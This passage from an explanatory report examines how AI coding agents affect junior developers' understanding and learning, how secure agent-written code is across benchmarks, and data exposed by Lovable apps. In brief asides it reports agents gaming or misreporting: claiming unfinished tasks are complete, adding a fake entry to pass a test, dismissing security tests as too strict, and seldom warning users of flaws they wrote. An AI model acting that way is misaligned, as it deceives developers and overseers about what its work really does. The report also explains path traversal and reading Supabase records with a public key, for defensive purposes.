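Releases are also an imperfect measure. One release can contain much more than another, and a team that updates a website every day may never publish one. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps at the start of a busy period, although the matching should remove some of that effect. Still, use of new software follows a similar pattern. New apps have become more common in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not grown in any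 of the three stores.

Another approach is to check whether merged code lasts, since code that soon needs rewriting was worth less than it seemed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that 91.7% of the lines people had added were still there after three weeks, compared with 81.8% for Claude Code and 96.1% for Copilot. Within the same projects, however, only Copilot's code differed significantly from people's, and it lasted longer. Much of the apparent difference between agents and people therefore seems to come from the projects they work on. An employer who compares a junior on a new, fast-changing website with a senior on a stable accounting system would have the same problem.

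## What junior developers understand and learn

Junior developers may get more done with an agent and still not understand how their own programs work. They may also not learn skills they would have gained by writing the code themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems, defining understanding as the ability to reason about and work with a particular program, and learning as gaining a skill that carries over to other programs.

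On the clinic's booking page, the agent made the database refuse a second booking for the same slot. If the clinic later wants group appointments, a junior who understands the page knows that this rule blocks them, and can check that the agent has adjusted the rule rather than deleted it. A junior who has learned the underlying skill will ask on the next project, perhaps a ticket shop, what happens when two people buy the last seat at the same moment.

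Anyone who checks an agent's work needs to understand the program well enough to tell whether a new change fits the rest of it, and needs enough programming skill to know which faults to look for.

### The Trio trial

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn less about a new library when an AI assistant helps them use it. The 52 participants worked with Trio, a Python library for programs that carry on with other work while they wait for something slow, such as a reply from a database. None of them had used it before.

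Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small pieces of code: a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and a record lookup that handles missing records. Everyone could search the web. A random half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, explain what code does and apply Trio's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz because people can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search.

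The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

To compare this result with others, it helps to use an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

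*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation.

In the Trio trial, the group without AI scored an average of 0.74 standard deviations higher than the AI group (*d* = 0.74). The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen person from the AI group about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large.

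The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which is worrying because people need debugging skills when an agent's code goes wrong. Shen and Tamkin suggest that participants without AI learned from their own mistakes. These participants ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin's explanation seems plausible, though the trial didn't test it separately.

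Of the 52 participants, whom Anthropic describes as "mostly junior", 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. They were new to the library used in the study, but most had already used Python's standard tool for the same kind of programming. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, but four people are too few to show much about real juniors.

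The trial also lasted only about an hour, no participant needed Trio for their job, and the assistant worked through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, because agents require less participation from the developer.

### Students who built a website with an agent

Balepur and colleagues tested an agent, though they measured understanding, not learning. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a 5×5 board and two symbols placed per turn. Half of the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a deliberately limited chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples of syntax, so they had to write most of the game themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

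The students had 50 minutes to build the game. They then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to look at it, apart from any snippets in the questions. Nobody had told them that these questions were coming. The agent group built more accurate games in less time but averaged about 67% on the questions, compared with 84% for the chatbot group. The gap depended heavily on the kind of question:

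| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this part of your code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

In the second row, guessing would give 50%, so students with the agent could barely recognize their own code. This matters less because a developer checking a change normally has the code on the screen. The third row is more troubling because those students often didn't know what a snippet was for even when they could see it. But the agent group was just as good as the other group at predicting what a change would do, which is a large part of checking an agent's work. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these prediction questions may have been too easy, though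 both groups got a quarter of them wrong.

The most important result for juniors concerns prior skill. Before the task, every student took a 12-question quiz on web programming. Balepur and colleagues then fitted a model of the form

*y* = β₀ + β₁*G* + β₂*B* + β₃*GB*,

where *y* is the result they want to predict, *B* is the quiz score, and *G* is 1 for the chatbot and 0 for the agent. The effect of prior skill is therefore β₂ with the agent and β₂ + β₃ with the chatbot. In the chatbot group, students who knew more built more accurate games. In the agent group, prior skill made no clear difference, because nearly everyone's game was accurate. But students who knew less still understood their code less well, whichever tool they used.

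So the agent lifted novices to the experts' accuracy without lifting their comprehension to the same level. An employer who looked only at the finished games couldn't have told which students understood them. ("Expert" here just means a student with a high quiz score. The students averaged more than five years of coding, so even the novices were probably not beginners.)

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their game: another way to win, colored symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the limited chatbot. The agent group did about as well as the other group, which seems to contradict the idea that weak understanding is a handicap. Balepur and colleagues explain it as two effects that cancel out. In their estimate, the change in the share of requirements met was

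0.177 (better code to start from) − 0.204 (weaker comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038,

or about 4 percentage points in the agent group's favor. The confidence interval runs from 16 points worse to 24 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a sizable difference in either direction. The split into separate effects is also less certain than a direct comparison of the groups, because nobody assigned students to understand their code well or badly.

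GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind current models. A newer agent might explain its work better, or might write so much more code at once that students understand even less. The study also covers only one small website. An AI model wrote the questions about each student's code, although the researchers found few faults in the samples they checked.

The students seemed to know how well they understood their code. Their own ratings rose and fell with their scores, unlike the METR participants' estimates of how much time AI had saved them. A senior colleague may therefore learn something by asking a junior how well they understand a change. Most of the students still preferred the agent to the chatbot, even though they knew it left them understanding their code less well.

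### Ways of working that preserve understanding

Some people learned a lot with AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users in the Trio trial into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
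| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so thinking about the code seems to be what matters.

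We should be careful with this table, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working. Better programmers may ask better questions, and someone who asks the assistant 15 times to fix the same program may do so because they are already lost.

The website experiment supports some of the same habits. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the questions about their code, while those who let changes through by sending the next prompt scored 62%. Students who put technical detail in their prompts also did better (74%) than those who pasted in the task description (65%). But the file-by-file reviewers knew more to begin with, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, so asking for explanations didn't go with better scores here either.

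Experiments that assign people to different kinds of help give better evidence. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) had 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses build an app for choosing university classes. They knew basic JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, the tool they had to use. One group worked by hand, and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The third used the same model but had to explain how its code worked before they could add any of it to the project. A second AI model graded each explanation and generated guiding questions if it was too shallow.

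After 90 minutes, Sankaranarayanan took the AI away and put a bug into everyone's app. A class would appear to be added but vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| Group | Average score of the app | Average time to build | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65% | 88 minutes | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 65 minutes | 16 of 26 |

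The explanations took a median of 14 minutes in total, and the group that had to give them still finished well ahead of the people who worked by hand. Most people in the group that gave explanations found the requirement annoying at first. In the unrestricted group, the six people who fixed the bug had asked the AI for an average of 4.2 explanations each, compared with 0.4 for the others.

These results probably overstate how much explaining helps in general, because the group had practiced the topic that the bug involved. The standard question was how the code "handles state updates", meaning how the app keeps track of changes such as a newly added class, and the bug was a fault in that tracking. Being slowed down may also have helped the group, as Sankaranarayanan acknowledges.

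Research outside programming also suggests that using AI can hurt learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a trial in high school mathematics in which ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, but without lowering exam grades. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in other trials with 1,222 participants, people who had used AI did worse once they lost access to it, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints.

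A junior developer can copy the easiest of these habits by asking why the agent did something before accepting it and by trying to explain the change in their own words. Anthropic points out that Claude Code and ChatGPT have learning modes meant to encourage this, but none of these experiments tested those modes.

### How long the effects last

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had 55 students write three short functions in C with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The students with ChatGPT scored higher on the tasks (89% against 69%) but lower when they answered questions about the work from memory. They scored 41% against 53% right after the session and 39% against 52% two days later, which suggests that the gap was not just a brief lapse of attention.

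Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap between them arose during the session and persisted. One likely reason for the gap is that the ChatGPT users spent only 16 minutes on the tasks, while the others spent 24. The gap might have been smaller if the ChatGPT users had spent another eight minutes studying their code.

Some studies find no loss of learning. *It's Complicated* (2026) reports an experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. An AI code generator improved their work during practice and made no significant difference to later tests, immediately or a week afterwards. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI scored 7 percentage points higher than the others on a test without it, and part of the gain was still there a week later. Those students had a session set aside for learning, while Shen and Tamkin told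 their participants to finish as fast as they could, which is closer to the situation of a junior developer with a deadline.

Few studies last for months, and few of those measure programming skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a trial with 120 people in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers twice, six months apart, but the questionnaires recorded how engineers see their work and did not test what they can do without AI.

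A three-month experiment with patent lawyers, summarized by Yao, may be the closest parallel to a junior developer's first months. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or badly. The researchers concluded that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If that also holds for programmers, an average could hide that some juniors benefit while others fall behind.

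Yao's own study covers the longest period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain.

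The effect is small, and it did not clearly appear among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, a shift towards AI-like practice was associated with somewhat better results. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practice more effectively and screen out those who use it to avoid practice. But the signs of AI use are indirect. Someone who switched to easier problems would also solve more of them at the first attempt, and would probably improve more slowly too.

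### Will understanding code still matter?

Perhaps it doesn't matter much whether junior developers understand the code that AI writes. Most programmers never read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, and few people think they should. Programming has been moving away from the machine's details for decades, and on this view English is the next programming language. One student in the website experiment asked "What's the point of learning all this" if the AI can build it. The experiments also took the AI away before testing people, which rarely happens at work. A current agent could probably find Sankaranarayanan's bug in a few minutes.

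This objection is at least partly right. Remembering your code word for word is not very useful when an agent can find any line in seconds, and Shen and Tamkin themselves expect low-level code writing to become less important.

Programmers can rely on a compiler's output without reading it because a compiler follows fixed rules, but an agent has to guess at whatever the instruction leaves out, and someone must notice if a guess was wrong. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the class appeared on the screen as if everything had worked, and a developer who never refreshed the page would have had no reason to ask an agent for help.

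People who don't program can notice some of these problems. The clinic's accountant, for example, may be the first to see that cancelled appointments have disappeared. But wondering who can open the list of bookings takes some knowledge of how websites work, and people without it may not realize they are missing anything. Sankaranarayanan cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI improved their work on tasks it could handle but made them 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly on a task it couldn't. The consultants couldn't know in advance which kind of task they had. They used GPT-4, which is now very old, but the limits of today's agents are also hard for users to see.

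Better agents make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find, as Chen and colleagues' tests suggested. People will also get less practice at finding them. As a warning, Yao cites colonoscopy results from hospitals that introduced AI assistance. When doctors there worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before it was introduced.

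The objection would be much stronger if agents became better than people at noticing when an agent's results are wrong. People would then mainly need to know what the clinic wants, and could leave the code alone. Agents aren't that reliable yet, since they still sometimes report that a task is complete when it isn't. It's hard to say how much a junior's understanding helps in the meantime, because these experiments took the agent away before testing people on quizzes and repairs. A more realistic test would plant a fault in the agent's work, let juniors keep using the agent, and count how many of them notice the fault.

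## Security flaws in generated code

Working code can be unsafe because the request tells the agent what the program must do but usually leaves out what it must refuse.

Suppose the clinic is leaving an older system and wants its staff to upload a ZIP archive of patient letters. The developer asks the agent for a function that unpacks the archive into a folder called "imports". For each file, the function does the following:

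1. It reads the file's name from the archive, such as "smith.pdf".
2. It adds the name to the folder's address, which gives "/site/imports/smith.pdf".
3. It writes the file there.

This works for every ordinary archive, but whoever makes an archive chooses the names in it, and ".." in a file address means "go up one folder". If an attacker tricks a receptionist into uploading an archive with a file named "../login.py", the function writes it to "/site/imports/../login.py", which is the same as "/site/login.py". This replaces the program that checks passwords with the attacker's file. Programmers call this flaw *path traversal*. To prevent it, the function has to work out each file's final address and refuse any that falls outside "imports", which takes a line or two of code. Some ready-made unpacking functions do this, but others don't.

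The import function would pass a hundred tests with ordinary archives, with or without that extra check. A functional test needs only an input and the right answer, while a security requirement covers every possible input, including ones designed to do harm. Even testing with a harmful input may not be enough. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two programs that return the same result when someone asks for a forbidden file. One refuses the request at once, while the other tries to open the file and happens to fail.

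### Earlier benchmarks

Researchers have been measuring how often working generated code is insecure for several years. In 2025, *BaxBench* reported successful attacks on about half of the working web programs each model wrote. Patir and colleagues tested models on 307 tasks, and every model wrote code that was both functional and secure on fewer than 15% of them.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests for real Python projects. Human programmers had once built each feature with a security flaw. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet that solved the most tasks wrote working code for 57% of them, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

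By April 2026, the best functional score on a leaderboard based on SusVibes was 84.9% and the best secure score was 24.0%, according to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Endor Labs, a security vendor, later found that cheating and scoring errors had inflated some results, but the gap remained after it corrected them, according to its *Recall not reasoning*. So agents had become much better at making features work, but the share of working solutions that were secure had risen only from about 21% to 28%.

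### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

The most thorough recent test dates from October 2026. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, started from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 came from public reports, and security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each vulnerability, the researchers took the flawed version of the project and removed code from it in three different amounts, which gave 450 tasks:

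- In a *function* task, the agent fills in one or more missing parts, with 155 lines on average.
- In a *file* task, it writes whole missing files, with 1,782 lines on average.
- In a *repository* task, it rebuilds a large part of the project, or all of it if the project is small, with 4,120 lines on average.

The agent got a description of what the missing code should do, with no mention of security. It could build and run the project and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and nobody to ask. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether a real attack on it succeeded.

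OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that hidden tests can be badly wrong. Here, many existing security tests only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. The experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. They then checked that the flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and that the repaired code passed both. Flawed code with the repair pasted in as a comment also had to fail the security tests.

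Each agent tried every task once:

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working programs | Functional and secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
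| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Nearly three-quarters of the working programs from even the best agents had the vulnerability. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest security score, so a team that chose among the six agents by functional tests alone would have picked the least secure one.

The best single agent solved 113 of the 450 tasks securely, while 198 tasks were solved securely by at least one agent. A second model might therefore catch some of the first one's flaws, but no agent solved the other 252 tasks securely.

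These scores don't mean that three-quarters of all agent-written code is unsafe. Every task contains a danger that human programmers had already missed at least once, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured hard cases. They ranked the publicly reported vulnerabilities by

difficulty = (*f* + *l* + *r*) / 3,

where *f* is the percentile rank of the number of files the repair changed, *l* that of the number of lines it changed, and *r* that of the project's size. On the other hand, the security tests look only for the one known vulnerability, so a program that passes them may have other flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since.

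### Weaknesses that agents almost never avoided

The results depended heavily on the kind of weakness. These figures combine all six agents:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes memory it shouldn't | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | An uploaded file or a file name gives access to the wrong place | 24.3% |
| Injection | The program runs part of an input as a command | 23.9% |
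| Deserialization | Loading a data file lets its author run code | 19.0% |
| Access control | People can see or change things they have no right to | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts harmful or excessive input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | A user makes the server fetch something private | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | The program reveals confidential data | 0.7% |

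The last figure amounts to one success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each defence requires. A careful programmer checks that a list isn't empty before reading its first item, whether or not security is a concern, and that habit prevents some memory flaws. But a programmer can't work out from good habits alone which data is confidential or which files a server may read for a visitor, because these are policies that appeared in neither the code nor the request.

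In one task, the agents had to restore a group of settings, including a password, in syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. Syft can print its settings in its reports, which users often publish. All six agents wrote the password setting in the same style as the settings around it, so the password appeared in the reports. A short label would have stopped syft from printing it, but no agent noted that the value was a password.

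The clinic's list of bookings has the same problem, and flaws like this have exposed people's data in published apps.

### Why more turns did not help

A turn is one step of the agent's loop, such as reading a file or running a test. Claude Fable 5 wrote the most secure code and used the fewest turns per task, about half as many as Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3. Each agent generally took about as many turns to write a secure program as to write one that worked but was vulnerable, except that Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 spent markedly more turns on their secure solutions to the largest tasks.

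Kimi-K3's work on a function that imports settings from an archive, much like the clinic's import function, suggests why. Kimi-K3 wrote its own tests, found that the function would falsely report success when given a damaged archive, fixed this, and finished with 33 passing checks. The function passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had loaded the files with the library's standard function, which lets a malicious file run code on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used a safer version from the same library.

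None of Kimi-K3's 33 checks tried a malicious file. Extra turns help when the agent can respond to a failed test, but none of these checks failed. Experts who read some of the unsuccessful attempts also found that when Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes treated the test as too strict.

All six agents completed fewer of the largest tasks than of the smallest, but for five of them, a higher share of the working programs was secure on the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure, including the old flaw, whereas one that builds a whole module chooses its own checks.

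### Why another study found 87%

Another study from October 2026, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* by Al Mamun and Uddin, seems to contradict these findings. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 attempted each of 48 tasks from CWEval, an older benchmark, five times. The code was functional in 94.2% of attempts and both functional and secure in 86.7%. So about 92% of the working programs were secure, compared with at most 28% in Wu and colleagues' test.

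The tasks in these studies must differ greatly in difficulty, because the use of different models can't explain most of the difference in results. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small and much older model, wrote functional and secure code 48.6% of the time on the full set of 119 CWEval tasks. It had a single attempt and no agent to run the code, yet it scored almost twice as high as Claude Fable 5 did on Wu and colleagues' tasks.

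Length is the most visible difference, but it is probably not the main reason. A CWEval solution averages about 10 lines, while even Wu and colleagues' function tasks average 155. However, going from 155 lines to more than 4,000 didn't make working code less secure.

The choice of weaknesses matters more. In a typical CWEval task, the agent writes one short function that receives a dangerous input directly, such as text for a web page's header, and the whole defence fits inside that function. Sometimes the request includes part of the security rule. For example, one task is to write a function that redirects visitors only to addresses within example.com, so the agent already knows what to refuse. Wu and colleagues' requests never include this information, and some of their tasks need a policy that the agent would have to work out.

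This still leaves a large gap for weaknesses that have a simple local defence. Wu and colleagues' agents wrote functional and secure code in only about a third of attempts where an input could run as a system command. Two other features of their test probably explain much of the remaining gap. They picked hard cases from flaws that real developers had missed, and they had the agent work inside the project that had the flaw, whereas a CWEval function stands alone. Half of these projects had more than 70,000 lines of code.

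Both benchmarks consist entirely of tasks with a known danger, so neither figure describes everyday programming. The 87% is a better guide to writing a short, self-contained function, such as one that cleans up a file name. Adding a page to the clinic's existing website, with rules about who may see what, is closer to Wu and colleagues' tasks.

Trying again helped very little, even on the easier benchmark. As in METR's tests, the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Claude Code succeeded at least once on 87.5% of the tasks and failed all five attempts at the other six.

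### Agents copy flaws from neighbouring code

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested whether the surrounding code affects the security of the code agents write. The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory error, removed the code there and asked agents to write it again. Each project had similar code elsewhere, and the researchers made two versions of that similar code, one with the necessary safety check and one without. The task was the same for both versions.

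The five agents' code was much less secure when the similar code was unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol did worst, falling from 91% secure to 42%. The average drop was 35 percentage points, and the smallest was 25.

The effect was much weaker in a second experiment, where three agents each wrote 96 new web programs next to finished ones they didn't need to read. When the finished programs were unsafe, the share of new programs that both worked and were secure fell by 3.4 percentage points on average. When they were safe, it rose by 4.4. Agents seem to copy flaws mainly when they rely on the existing code for their task, as they usually must in an established project. The flaw also has to be relevant to the new task, since existing programs with unrelated weaknesses made little difference.

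Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to check the vulnerable code they had just written for bugs, and the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they attributed it in 76.5% of cases to following similar, equally flawed code elsewhere. But the agents rarely warned the user without being asked. Three of the five never did so in their final messages, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, did so for only 11.8% of its vulnerable programs.

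A developer can therefore benefit from asking for a review once the code is finished. We don't know how many false alarms this would produce, because Sun and colleagues asked only about vulnerable code. The 20 cases also all had similar code nearby, so the effect may be smaller in other projects. An agent's explanation of its own choices isn't very strong evidence, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison.

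Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, as many guidance files do, made them more likely to copy flaws. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between safe and unsafe surroundings grew to 39–55 points. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general reminder about security, reduced the gap to 11–32 points. But in the web experiment, agents that got the warning also learned less from good examples.

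Suppose a junior developer asks a coding assistant for a bookings page that works "like the invoice page". If the invoice page never checks who is logged in, the bookings page probably won't either. The next assistant to work on the code will then have two bad examples to follow, so it makes sense to fix the invoice page first.

### What security instructions gain and cost

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues repeated their test with four of the models and added one sentence, which asked for code that was functional, secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities":

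| Model | Functional and secure, no reminder | Functional and secure, with reminder | Change in functional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

For three of the models, one sentence brought a very large gain with almost no downside. Older models seem to have benefited less. *Broken by Default* (2026), which tested models such as GPT-4o, found that security instructions lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which kind of weakness to avoid, its score for code that was both functional and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%.

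But even with the reminder, most of the code in Wu and colleagues' test was insecure or broken, and the scores for information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom. A general reminder doesn't specify which data is private.

Security instructions can also make a program reject valid input. In Al Mamun and Uddin's test, asking Claude Code to write secure code raised the share of secure code from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of functional code from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that was both secure and functional rose by only about one point. Another model in the study, which had received descriptions of possible weaknesses, had to block line breaks in a web page's header. Its code blocked them but also rejected a valid list of languages.

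In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave agents detailed security requirements chosen for each task. On 59 of Patir and colleagues' tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%, while the share that passed every functional test fell from 42% to 34%. The share that passed both rose from 20% to 31%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Farinha wrote the security manual behind the requirements and ran each task only once.

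Some of the lost functionality was due to the tests. In a second experiment, on 28 *BaxBench* tasks, one program failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the test used "pass1". A security expert might prefer the stricter program, but in a real system it could lock out existing users with shorter passwords, including many of the clinic's patients.

There is another cost that functional tests don't measure. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex build 100 web applications each, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. Automatic scanners then searched all 400 for possible flaws. In the statistical model,

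expected findings with the paragraph = 0.65 × expected findings without it,

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.71 for the multiplier. The reduction was about equal for both tools. Serious warnings about the agents' own code fell by nearly half. But the applications relied on about twice as many outside packages, and the total number of serious warnings about those packages rose. The paragraph mentioned passwords and login sessions, so the agents often added login systems to applications that had no users. Claude Code's median building time also almost doubled, from 180 to 350 seconds. These are scanner warnings, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them.

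Al Mamun and Uddin built SecGent to make generated code more secure without losing functionality. It looks up likely weaknesses in a public catalogue and writes a functional test and a security test before any code exists. If the code fails either test, an agent tries to repair it. SecGent keeps a repair only if it fixes one kind of failure without causing the other. On the same 48 tasks, 93.3% of its programs were functional and secure, compared with 87.9% for Claude Code with a security instruction.

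But its tests can be wrong. In one case, an agent wrote a correct function for listing a folder's contents, but the test required the folder's own name in the list. The agent then added a fake entry to pass the test.

SecGent's catalogue can indicate that a list of bookings needs protection, but it can't supply the rule that receptionists may see every booking while patients may see only their own. The developer has to give the agent that rule. The agent can then treat it like any other requirement and write a test that logs in as one patient and tries to open another patient's booking.

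## Data exposed by apps published without review

A rule that patients may see only their own bookings has no effect unless part of the system enforces it. On a traditional website, the browser sends every request to a program on the server, which identifies the user and returns only what that person may see. Apps from build-and-host platforms often have no such program. Many Lovable apps keep their data with Supabase, a database hosting company, and the visitor's browser queries the database directly. People start a million new projects on Lovable every week, and many of them automatically get a Supabase database, according to Supabase.

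### How a stranger can read every record

Suppose the clinic's booking page worked this way:

1. A patient opens the page, and the browser downloads its code. The code includes the database's address and a *public key*, which is the same for every visitor.
2. The patient logs in, and the page asks the database for this patient's bookings.
3. The database checks the key and the login against its access rules.
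4. It returns the bookings that match the request and that the rules allow.

Anyone can copy the public key from the page's code and send a different request, this time for all the bookings. As Supabase's *Aikido* explains, the design expects visitors to have the key, and its safety relies on *row-level security*. This is a set of rules inside the database that decide which rows (here, which bookings) each person may read or change. A request for all the bookings would return the following:

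| Row-level security for the bookings | Stranger without a login | Logged-in patient |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Every booking | Every booking |
| On, and any logged-in user may read bookings | Nothing | Every booking |
| On, and patients may read their own bookings | Nothing | Only their own |
| On, with no rules yet | Nothing | Nothing |

A developer who tests the page as a patient will see no difference between the first three settings, because the page requests only that patient's bookings. Only the last setting visibly breaks the page, and it exposes no data. According to *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026), row-level security is off for a new table until someone turns it on, so the developer or the agent has to know to do so. Without row-level security, strangers may also be able to change or delete bookings.

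An access rule can also reveal too much without looking wrong. The booking page has to show visitors which slots are taken. If the times and the patients' names are in the same rows, a rule that lets visitors read those rows gives them the names too. One solution is to keep the times in a separate table.

### The Crissy Field study

In November 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt and Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, reported that thousands of Lovable apps had this kind of problem. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lovable-Apps*, gives the main figures:

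| Group | Number | Share of the group above |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable projects in a public web archive, December 2025 to September 2026 | 159,041 | |
| Projects that used Supabase | 34,545 | 22% |
| Sites that sent database records on the first visit, without a login | 24,664 | 71% |
| Sites whose records included email addresses | 7,403 | 30% |

The researchers then used the public key to request more records, without changing anything. They found more than 200,000 chat messages, 80,000 forum profiles and 1,000 records with passport numbers, as well as 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. They didn't download whole databases, so the true amounts could be larger.

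Many of the 24,664 sites were probably not leaking anything. An online shop has to send its product list and prices to every visitor, and the clinic's page has to send the free slots. Even an email address may be a public contact address or invented test data, so Crissy Field doesn't treat the 30% as a confirmed leak rate. A record is a leak only if its owner didn't mean strangers to see it, and a scan from outside can't determine that for thousands of sites.

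Ganglani's narrower figure is more useful. An automatic classifier flagged about 4,000 apps as exposing sensitive data, about 16% of the sites that sent records and 12% of all the projects that used Supabase. Some of these may be false alarms, but the study may also have missed leaks because it left out Lovable's own database service, introduced in late 2025. The web archive isn't a representative sample of Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security checks. The examples alone establish that the leaks are real and numerous, but the share of all Lovable apps that leak is still unknown.

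### Apps left public by default

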